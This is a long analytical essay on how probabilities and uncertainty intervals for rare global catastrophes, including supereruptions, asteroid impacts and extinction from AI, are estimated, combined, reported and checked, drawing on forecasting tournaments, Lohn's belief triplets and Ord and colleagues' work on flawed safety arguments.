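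No number in the table is an exceedance probability for deaths. The supereruption rate implies a 0.67% chance of a supereruption per century. Willis and colleagues expect such an eruption to kill hundreds of millions to billions of people, a range that includes a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million. The chance of losing a tenth of humanity to a supereruption this century could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 0.67%.

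The nuclear figures measure how much published estimates disagree, and they cover a century instead of the thirty years Congress asked about. At a constant hazard rate, an 80% probability over a century is equivalent to 38% over thirty years.

Even the supereruption rate is less certain than its two digits suggest. The return periods that Willis and colleagues collected range from 14,300 to 714,000 years, a fifty-fold difference. Erosion and burial destroy the evidence of old eruptions, and the estimated return period has shortened as researchers have improved their corrections for the missing ones. One of the newer estimates, by Rougier and colleagues, is 17,000 years, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years that excludes an earlier estimate of about 133,000.

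The long-run frequency of large asteroid impacts is probably too high to use as a forecast. Astronomers have found most of the asteroids over a kilometre wide that could collide with Earth, and none of those found poses a risk for at least a century. The remaining danger comes from undiscovered asteroids and from comets, which are harder to detect in time.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger objection to probabilities of human extinction from AI. To estimate a probability from experience, an analyst needs a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor consider several candidates, including accidents that caused mass deaths, and conclude that none of them bears on whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They argue that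 without a reference class, the estimates lack the justification that policymakers need to make legitimate decisions.

This is a good argument against extrapolating from past events, but analysts can also build an estimate from the parts of a problem, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors. For AI, though, nobody has comparable data on the parts either.

### Reporting belief and ignorance separately

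Lohn (2026) proposes a middle course, which is to keep the numbers but use more than one. The proposal appears in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI apocalypse.) Lohn distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. Willis and colleagues use these terms differently, calling uncertainty "aleatory" if research could in principle resolve it and "epistemic" if the answer is unknowable.

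Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Nobody knows what is on the other three. The evidence for rolling a star is one side in six and the evidence against it is two in six, which leaves three in six for ignorance. Lohn writes this as a "confidence triplet",

[C, N, I] = [1/6, 2/6, 3/6],

where C is the certainty that the event will happen, N the certainty that it won't, and I the ignorance. The three always add up to one. Two measures follow from them:

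- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for the event, C. For the star it is 17%.
- **Plausibility** is whatever the evidence against the event leaves open, 1 − N. For the star it is 67%.

The gap between the two is the ignorance. When there is none, both are equal to the probability.

Lohn calculates a probability from the triplet as C / (C + N), which gives 33% for the star. This assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Assuming instead that each hidden side is equally likely to be a star or a blank gives 42%. The evidence doesn't show which assumption is right, and a person who hears only "33%" or "42%" can't tell that half the die is hidden.

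Lohn applies the idea to the project in which a worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. These triplets would produce those probabilities:

| Group | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Worried | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

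With these triplets, the groups agree exactly on the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility, and the groups' stated reasons suggest they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe. The worried group, for example, gave weight to the fact that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

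The worried group's 25% would also be very fragile on this reading. Moving a tenth of a percentage point from ignorance to evidence for catastrophe would double their probability to 50%, but their Belief would still be only 0.15%.

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An analyst who doubts an expert can discount that expert's answers. If the expert's triplet is [0.2, 0.8, 0] and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, the first two numbers shrink to 0.06 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.7 is assigned to ignorance.

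### Combining the experts

The method becomes difficult to use when analysts combine several experts' estimates. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. Before combining these estimates, the analyst has to find out whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or confidence that no catastrophe will happen.

Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.15 and another gives it 0.20, and the remaining 0.85 and 0.80 are treated as confidence that none will happen. Multiplying the experts' numbers gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on safety. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 3% and raises Plausibility to 32%.

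Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes a geometric mean of their numbers and rescales the results to add up to one. Here is what each rule gives for the two experts:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
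| Ignorance | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 100% |
| No catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| No catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| No catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

The same two answers can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. This supports Lohn's complaint that "15%" and "20%" are ambiguous, but it also means an analyst can change the result tenfold by choosing an interpretation and a rule.

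The 4.2% from Dempster's rule is lower than either expert's figure, so Belief and Plausibility aren't always limits on the probability. Lohn points out that Bayes' theorem also gives 4.2%. That is true only if both experts started at 50%, which means each has found evidence against a catastrophe. If both had started at 1%, and independent evidence had raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, the theorem would give 81%. Few people start at 50%, so 4.2% is probably wrong for most pairs of experts.

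Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts strongly disagree. One expert might be 99% certain that the next catastrophe will be a war, and another 99% certain that it will be an eruption, with each assigning the remaining 1% to a pandemic. The rule would then make a pandemic 100% certain, because it is the only cause that neither expert has ruled out.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxes and that no rule is best in every case. Experts may also be less accurate about Belief than about probability, since they have less practice estimating it. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication, and the two extra questions would help with that even if nobody combined the answers.

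### Ranges of probability

Analysts can also express ignorance by using a set of probability distributions instead of one. The highest and lowest exceedance probabilities in the set at each size of loss form an upper and a lower curve. Engineers call this pair of curves a probability box, one of the alternatives Lohn lists.

For supereruptions, an analyst might accept any return period from 5,200 to 48,000 years, treating the ends of Rougier and colleagues' interval as firm limits. The analyst also needs a range for the chance that an eruption kills a given share of humanity. The ranges in the second column are invented:

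| Share lost, at least | Chance if an eruption happens | Lower curve, per century | Upper curve, per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% to 100% | 0.10% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 10% to 80% | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0% to 20% | 0% | 0.4% |

At a 10% population loss, the curves differ by a factor of about 70. The return period accounts for a factor of nine and the death toll for a factor of eight, so better geological evidence alone could not eliminate the difference.

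These curves look like Kaplan and Garrick's percentile curves, but the analyst gives no weights to the distributions in the set. There is therefore no median or mean curve, and the middle of the range is not treated as more likely than the ends. The upper curve may not match any distribution in the set. Suppose one model gives a 2% probability of losing at least 1% of the population and a 0.1% probability of losing at least 10%, while another gives 1% and 0.5%. The upper curve then joins 2% to 0.5%, a combination that neither model predicts.

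A range is useful when the answer depends on a prior. For example, someone with no reason to prefer either of the two analysts' priors for unlisted catastrophes could report the analysts' final estimates as a range, from 0.00014 to 0.0028 a year.

But a range that allows every prior is useless. In that example, the frequency was either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. One of the allowed priors puts 100% probability on 1 in 100. No evidence can change that prior, so the top of the range will stay at 1 in 100 however many centuries pass without a catastrophe. To learn from the evidence, the analyst has to exclude some priors as unreasonable, which is itself a judgement about probability.

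### Whether choices reveal probabilities

Critics of this argument reply that people who have to act can't avoid probabilities. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a measure that would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. If it wants to minimise expected costs, it should buy the measure when the probability of the catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. A government that declines is acting as if the probability is lower. If its analysts have refused to give a figure, it is still making that judgement implicitly, but nobody can examine or dispute it.

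Analysts who ignore a catastrophe because they can't quantify its probability may well be treating that probability as zero. Farber (2022) warns in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that ignoring such catastrophes can seriously skew the results of cost-benefit analysis.

Willis and colleagues themselves judge likelihoods without giving numbers. They call a nuclear detonation caused solely by a badly designed AI system the "least likely scenario", and think AI is much more likely to contribute to a human mistake. They also consider AI about as likely as humans to cause a global environmental catastrophe, "which seems high as it is". A reader can't tell whether "high" means 2% or 40%. By contrast, the survey *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* covers methods from opinion polls to fault trees, notes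 that each has limitations, and recommends that researchers use them more widely.

Defenders of imprecision answer that a choice need not reveal a single probability. Suppose someone can win a prize by betting on a fair coin or on Lohn's die. They prefer the coin to a bet that the die will show a star, and also to a bet that it won't. No single probability explains both choices, because the first suggests that a star has less than a 50% chance and the second suggests more. A range can explain both. The chance of a star could be as low as 17% and the chance of no star as low as 33%, so a cautious person prefers the coin's known 50% each time. The economist Daniel Ellsberg made choices of this kind famous in 1961.

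The same reasoning applies to the government. If its analysts can say only that the probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, a cautious government will buy the measure and one that demands strong evidence won't. The two governments respond differently to ignorance, and neither has to believe that the probability is above or below 1 in 10,000. If the whole range were above 1 in 10,000, both would buy it. In *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled* (2006), Popper, Lempert and Bankes build on this idea by using computers to look for strategies that work well across many plausible futures. Lempert later helped to write the RAND assessment.

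This kind of caution can lead people to turn down a certain gain. A person who judges each bet by its worst case would pay at most 17 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the die shows a star, and at most 33 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Offered each ticket separately at 40 cents, they would refuse both, although buying the pair for 80 cents would guarantee a 20-cent profit. They would buy both if they considered the tickets together, but governments often decide on one programme at a time.

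The critics are also right that someone has to decide which futures are plausible. An analyst who leaves out a future in which a supereruption happens every 500 years has judged it too improbable to matter. Defenders can accept this, because setting a range commits the analyst to much less than choosing a single probability. The analyst has to say whether 1% is possible, but not whether it is more likely than 0.1%. The entry for AI in the RAND summary doesn't give even a range. "Deeply uncertain" is compatible with one chance in a million and with one in two, so an official deciding how much to spend on prevention would have to guess the range.

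## What an uncertainty interval around a catastrophe probability means

A range around a probability is useful only if readers know what varies across it. A range of 1% to 40% around an estimate of 10% could describe one analyst's belief about how often a catastrophe occurs, a model's results under different assumptions, the error in a survey's median, or the answers of six people who disagree. Researchers often report these in the same format, although each would narrow for different reasons.

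### Four kinds of range

| Kind of range | What varies across it | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about a frequency | The frequencies that one analyst thinks plausible | More evidence about such events |
| Model inputs | A model's result as its assumptions change | Better data on the inputs |
| Sampling error | The medians that similar panels would give | A larger panel |
| Panel spread | The answers of different forecasters | Agreement between them |

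Kaplan and Garrick's percentile curves show belief about a frequency. A range produced by varying a model's inputs reflects only the inputs that the modeller chose to try. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, by Beard, Rowe and Fox, gives an extreme example, in which researchers estimated the chance that experiments altering influenza viruses will cause a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby combined the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that biosecurity then fails. Fouchier used the same simple model, but his estimate differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million. A range based on either side's inputs would probably have excluded the other's estimate.

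Sampling error and panel spread are easy to confuse because both come from surveys. The panel spread was very wide in the 2022 tournament, where the middle 90% of answers on human extinction from AI by 2100 are widely reported to run from about one in a million to 37%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) gives the 5th percentile as 0.0000012% a year and the 95th as 0.593% a year. Over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, these rates compound to 0.00009% and 37%, which matches the reported range. However, the range excludes the seven of 163 forecasters who answered exactly zero, and including them would lower the bottom of the range.

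For extinction from any cause, the same calculation gives a range from 0.001% to 49%. The tournament's organisers also calculated 95% intervals for each group's median, and the upper limits were only two to five times the lower ones. The wide range shows how much the forecasters disagreed and the narrow intervals show how precisely the organisers could estimate the medians, but neither shows how sure any forecaster was.

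The interval around the median is narrow because it depends only on the answers near the middle. In a random sample of 100 forecasters, the interval runs roughly from the 40th-lowest answer to the 61st. With 400 forecasters, it would run from about the 45th percentile to the 55th, while the spread of the forecasters' answers would stay much the same.

This calculation treats the forecasters as a random sample of some larger group, but volunteers are not a random sample. A small change in who takes part can change the result considerably. Hadshar reports that the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the tournament's 29 AI experts, but 2% when the same forecasts were limited to the 21 experts who also answered a later survey.

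### Samotsvety's table

In 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that various dangers would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. These are some of their results:

| Danger | Estimate | Range | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third world war | 12% | 5% to 40% | Lowest and highest forecasts |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% | Lowest and highest forecasts |
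| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% | Lowest and highest forecasts |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2% to 2% | 90% interval from a model |
| Solar storm | 0.2% | 0.00066% to 0.71% | 90% interval from a model |

The original table labels each estimate as a forecaster aggregate or a model's result, but only a footnote explains that the range has a different meaning in each case. Only three people gave forecasts for biological weapons, and the range is narrow because they happened to agree. A reader who misses the footnote will think the narrow range means that biological weapons are the best understood danger in the table. One forecaster's comment describes a model in which the chance runs from 0.4% to 3% over the decade, a much wider range that doesn't appear in the table.

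The range for AI has the same gap. One forecaster wrote, "I oscillate a bunch between 0.2% and 20%", which is a hundredfold range, while the six submitted forecasts differ only fortyfold. Some of the difference between forecasts may come from the wording of the question, since one forecaster counted wars fought with AI and another wasn't sure whether to count them.

One person can also set either end of a range from the lowest forecast to the highest. Samotsvety's detailed results for a third world war list forecasts of 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%, with an average of 15%, but the summary gives a range that starts at 5% and an average of 12%. One more forecast of 5% would explain both differences. As a panel grows, this kind of range can only widen or stay the same, while the interval for the median usually shrinks.

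The solar storm interval is the product of two ranges. Samotsvety put the chance of a storm at least as large as the Carrington event of 1859 at 4.1% to 11.3% per decade, and the chance that such a storm would kill a million people at 0.01% to 10%. Multiplying the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives a range of 0.0004% to 1.1%. This is too wide for a 90% interval because, as Beard, Rowe and Fox warn, two independent inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. The published interval of 0.00066% to 0.71% results if each input has a lognormal distribution and its range covers the middle 90%.

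The arithmetic is sound, but the thousandfold range for the death toll is a guess, so the 90% describes what the forecasters believe, not a measured error rate. The interval also depends on the methods they chose. They cite David Roodman, who fitted a curve to recent storms and estimated a 0.7% chance per decade of another Carrington event, well below their 4.1%. Beard, Rowe and Fox quote another researcher as saying that the chance of such a storm is "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

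For volcanoes, Samotsvety tried three methods. Counting past eruptions that would kill a million people today gave 1.5% to 5% per decade. The time since Tambora erupted in 1815 gave 0.47% to 2.35%, and the frequency of eruptions of different sizes gave 0.094% to 0.48%. The highest and lowest of these ranges don't overlap, so the choice of method mattered more than the uncertain inputs within each. The published 0.2% to 2% is a compromise that Samotsvety calls a judgment call.

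### How the choice of average changes the headline

Most readers remember the single number beside the range, and that number depends on how the analyst combines the forecasters' answers. Suppose five people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40%. The median is the middle answer, and the geometric mean is the fifth root of all five answers multiplied together. The table also shows how the results change if the lowest or highest forecaster gives a different answer.

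| Forecasts | Median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 1% | 0.83% | 10.2% |
| 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | 1% | 0.33% | 10.2% |
| 40% becomes 80% | 1% | 0.96% | 18.2% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answers and barely on the lowest. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so dividing the lowest answer by 100 changes it more than doubling the highest does. Neither change affects the median.

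The right choice depends on why the forecasters differ. If a reader thinks exactly one of them has the right probability but has no idea which, the reader's own probability should be the arithmetic mean, 10.2%. If all five interpreted the same evidence and each was wrong by some random factor, the median or the geometric mean would be a better guess. A reader can't tell from the answers alone which is the case.

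Samotsvety takes the geometric mean of the odds, where a probability of 20% means odds of one to four. This ensures that the combined probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the five probabilities in the example doesn't, because it gives 0.83% for catastrophe and 88% for no catastrophe. Samotsvety's six forecasts for AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Its method gives 9.7%, while their median is 13% and their arithmetic mean is 17.3%.

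The averages differed more in the 2022 tournament. Grilo excluded answers of zero and found that the average annual probability of extinction from AI was 0.0055% by the geometric mean, 0.013% by the median and 0.12% by the arithmetic mean, so the highest average was 22 times the lowest. The forecasters' individual answers varied far more, with the 95th percentile 489,000 times the 5th.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers, so zeros have to be handled separately. Grilo excluded them, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but supposed that these forecasters meant an extremely low risk. If so, excluding them removes the most optimistic people on the panel. Replacing the seven zeros, which came from 4% of the panel, with the lowest answer above zero would cut the geometric mean from 0.0055% to 0.0023%.

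### Whether a one-off event can have an interval

The century up to 2100 will happen only once, and humanity will either survive it or not. Some people conclude that a probability for such an event can't have an interval around it. If a probability is a degree of belief, someone who thinks 1% and 19% are equally likely to be the right figure has a 10% degree of belief that the event will happen. They should use 10% for a single bet on it, and knowing the range wouldn't change that bet.

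The interval could instead surround a quantity separate from the belief. For Kaplan and Garrick, that quantity is how often the event would occur over many imagined repetitions. This makes sense for volcanic eruptions, because volcanic activity is much the same from one century to the next. It is harder to apply to the first century with advanced AI, because someone must decide what would change between repetitions. If nothing changed, the result might be the same every time, making the frequency 0% or 100%. If governments, companies and technical discoveries all varied, the frequency would depend on how much they varied.

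An interval can also describe how far a person expects their probability to move as they learn more. Suppose two analysts both put the risk at 5%. After another year of research, one expects to give a figure between 4% and 6%. The other sees about a 15% chance of ending up at 30% and an 85% chance of ending up at 0.5%. Each analyst's possible future estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must average out at today's 5%, or the analyst should already have a different estimate. For a danger with no natural series of trials, this kind of interval is more useful because it doesn't require imagining that history repeats. It also helps someone deciding whether to pay for the research.

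### Uncertain annual rates

Even someone who uses only averages needs an interval when a forecast covers many years. A risk known to be 1% a year has the same average annual rate as one that is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year.

| Period | Known rate of 1% a year | Equal chances of 0.1% and 1.9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 1% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 100 years | 63% | 47% |
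| 1,000 years | Over 99.99% | 82% |

Over a century, a rate of 0.1% a year gives a 9.5% chance of at least one catastrophe, and a rate of 1.9% gives 85.3%. The average of these two chances is 47%. Averaging the annual rates first gives 1%, and a constant rate of 1% a year gives a 63% chance over the century.

The average number of catastrophes per century is one in both cases, provided that people survive to face the next. But when the rate is uncertain, the catastrophes are concentrated in the dangerous case, where a second or third doesn't raise the chance of having at least one. Uncertainty about the rate therefore makes a century with no catastrophes more likely. It also raises the chance of four or more in the century, from about 2% to about 6%.

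This holds only if the rate is unknown but fixed. If a new coin toss decided each year whether the rate was 0.1% or 1.9%, the probability for the century would be 63% again. An analyst who reports a range of annual rates should therefore say whether the rate stays the same from year to year.

The effect is small for rare events. At one-hundredth of the rates in the table, the probabilities over a century are 0.995% and 0.991%. The effect is larger when some forecasters give very high rates, as they did in the tournament. The arithmetic mean of 0.12% a year would give an 8.9% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The average of the forecasters' own probabilities for 2100 must be lower, because the highest annual rate on the panel, 3.19%, already gives a 92% chance by then, and a probability can't exceed 100%.

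### When the argument behind a number may be wrong

A model's interval usually assumes that the model is right, which is why the corrected return period for an epidemic like the 1918 influenza could fall so far outside the original interval.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that this matters most when a calculated probability is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then

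P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report provides only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The probability that the argument is wrong and a catastrophe occurs is then one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

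Ord and colleagues argue that the possibility of a mistake should raise an estimate of one in a billion because, although the real risk could be lower, almost any alternative is higher. For the same reason, doubts about an argument should lower a probability close to 100%. In the middle of the scale, the correction is small and might change 10% to 10.001%.

Most arguments probably have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1% to 2% of drugs are given at the wrong dose.

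"Probing the Improbable" suggests judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the American physicists' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

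Their main example is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York was that it would create strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of their own kind. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet the stars are still there. One team used this to calculate a risk of less than two in a billion per year of operation. The team's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

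The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. The Earth's survival is only weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year. This example is good evidence that experts miss errors in important arguments. But the corrected upper limit on the risk was lower than the original one, so an error in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean there is danger.

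Ord and colleagues considered the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, where the main worry was black holes. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of destroying the Earth and its 6.5 billion people would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, meeting that limit would require the chance of disaster, given that the argument was wrong, to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and they called for more analysis.

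The weak point is P(X | not A), which they admit is the hardest part to estimate. With the calculated risk at one in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, the answer depends almost entirely on it:

| Risk if the argument is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

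When a safety argument fails, people are left with whatever they believed about the risk before they heard it. They believed that dropping a pencil carried practically no risk, and Ord and colleagues say that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. For a collider, somebody has proposed a way it could cause a catastrophe, but physicists could reasonably disagree about whether that justifies a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that an estimate is too precise than for producing a new one.

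A second argument, independent of the first and equally reliable, would cut the chance that both are wrong to one in a million. In the original example, the overall risk would fall from one in a million to about two in a billion. The Large Hadron Collider's defenders had in effect done this with black holes. They argued first that any black hole would evaporate at once. If black holes didn't evaporate, cosmic rays would also have created them, and any dangerous ones would already have destroyed the Earth unless they could shed their electric charge and pass through it. Known physics makes shedding that charge unlikely for a black hole that doesn't evaporate. Even if they could shed it, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

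### Confidence as a separate statement

Nobody can calculate the chance that a whole method is wrong, so some researchers would describe it in words. Beard, Rowe and Fox recommend reporting probability and confidence separately, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. In IPCC reports, "likely" describes the chance of an outcome, while "high confidence" describes the IPCC authors' judgement of whether a finding is valid, based on the evidence and the level of agreement. An outcome can therefore be judged unlikely with high confidence, as a large asteroid impact is, or with low confidence.

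A review of dozens of published claims about the probability of existential hazards found that many gave no measure of uncertainty, even where adding one would have taken little extra work. The review suggests that the main reason is reputation, because an expert who admits to being unsure seems less credible. It also notes that a few hours of training can teach most people to estimate their own uncertainty reliably.

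A confidence label is easier to produce than Lohn's triplets, and it warns readers when a precise number has little support. But it combines the amount of evidence with the level of expert agreement, so "medium confidence" could mean that experts agree on the basis of very little evidence or that they disagree about a great deal of it. An official who reads "1%, low confidence" also can't tell whether 10% is a serious possibility, so the label works better beside a range than in place of one.

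### What a report has to state

An uncertainty interval doesn't help readers who misunderstand the central estimate. In its first report on its AI panel, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute stated that the average expert gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% probability. But the experts had been asked to forecast what share of the panel would say in December 2030 that rapid progress was the closest match to reality. After readers pointed this out online, the institute reworded the finding to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose that scenario.

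The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose rapid progress is different from the probability that most of the panel will choose it. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress, while another might see a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect a share of 23%, but the first gives no chance of a majority for rapid progress, and the second gives a 23% chance. A range around the 23% would be a range of predicted vote shares, which readers could easily mistake for uncertainty about the speed of AI progress.

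A report has to state the question people answered and what its interval covers. For a panel, it should say which average it used, how many people answered, how it treated zeros, and whether the interval describes the spread of answers or the error in the median. For a model, it should list which inputs varied and which stayed fixed, and give the analyst's estimate of the chance that the true value lies outside the interval because the method is wrong. If the interval is for an annual rate, readers also need to know whether the rate would persist.

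A report could describe the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI this way: "Of 163 forecasters, seven answered zero. Among the other 156, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 1.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0.0001% to 37%. This range shows how much the forecasters disagreed, and does not include any forecaster's own uncertainty."

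## Whether probabilities of rare catastrophes can be checked

A reader can understand a probability and its interval without knowing whether the probability is accurate. It is easy to check a weather forecaster by collecting the days on which she gave a 30% chance of rain and counting how often it rained. The same check is impossible for a 3% chance of extinction in a century, because it would require many centuries with that forecast, and the outcome of a single century gives little evidence of whether the forecast was accurate.

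Astral Codex Ten makes this point about the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, which were about 3% from the experts and 0.4% from the superforecasters. If humanity survives to 2100, the experts will have given that outcome a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.6%. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right would then be 50.7% confident in the superforecasters. Reaching 95% would take about 110 such periods in a row without an extinction.

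Higher forecasts over shorter periods are only slightly easier to test. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The table compares a forecast of exactly 10% with an imagined critic's 0.1%, and adds the tournament's forecasts for two thresholds. In each row, the reader starts out equally confident in both forecasts.

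| Forecasts compared | Confidence in the lower one if nothing happens | Confidence in the higher one if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100: 0.4% or 3% | 50.7% | Nobody left to judge |
| Extinction within a decade: 0.1% or 10% | 52.6% | Nobody left to judge |
| Loss of over 10% of humanity by 2100: 9% or 20% | 53.2% | 69% |

Survivors could score a forecast of losing a tenth of humanity whether or not the loss happened. A forecast of extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, and then the lowest forecast always gets the best score. The usual Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. After a safe century, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009, one of 0.4% scores 0.000016 and one of zero scores 0. A prize for accuracy would therefore reward people for answering zero, whatever they believed.

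The tournament's organisers avoided this by paying people to predict the answers of experts and superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his team had tested the method by giving short-range questions to 1,500 members of the public. A third had no reward for accuracy, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. But superforecasters are known to be good at short-range questions, and if they are wrong about extinction, people earn money under this method for predicting the mistake.

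### The tournament's short-range forecasts

Researchers can also check how accurately the same people forecast questions that resolve within a few years. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that work on existential risk offers slow feedback on accuracy and only "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

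| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the corresponding forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

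Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation.

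The typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen. This seriously limits what the scores can show about forecasting catastrophes, because a rule that always predicts "no change" will score very well until the year a catastrophe occurs.

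The AI results favor the experts, but less strongly than they would if the four outcomes in the table were independent. In that case, the experts' probabilities would make the whole set 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would. Progress in language models was behind all four outcomes, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also describes two other contests, run by Steinhardt on AI benchmarks, in which experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did.

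Underestimating AI progress does not necessarily mean underestimating the danger. According to Astral Codex Ten, the tournament's organisers later asked superforecasters to suppose that AI as capable as humans would exist by 2070. Their median probability of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, still only a third of the experts' figure. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what such an AI would do, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that.

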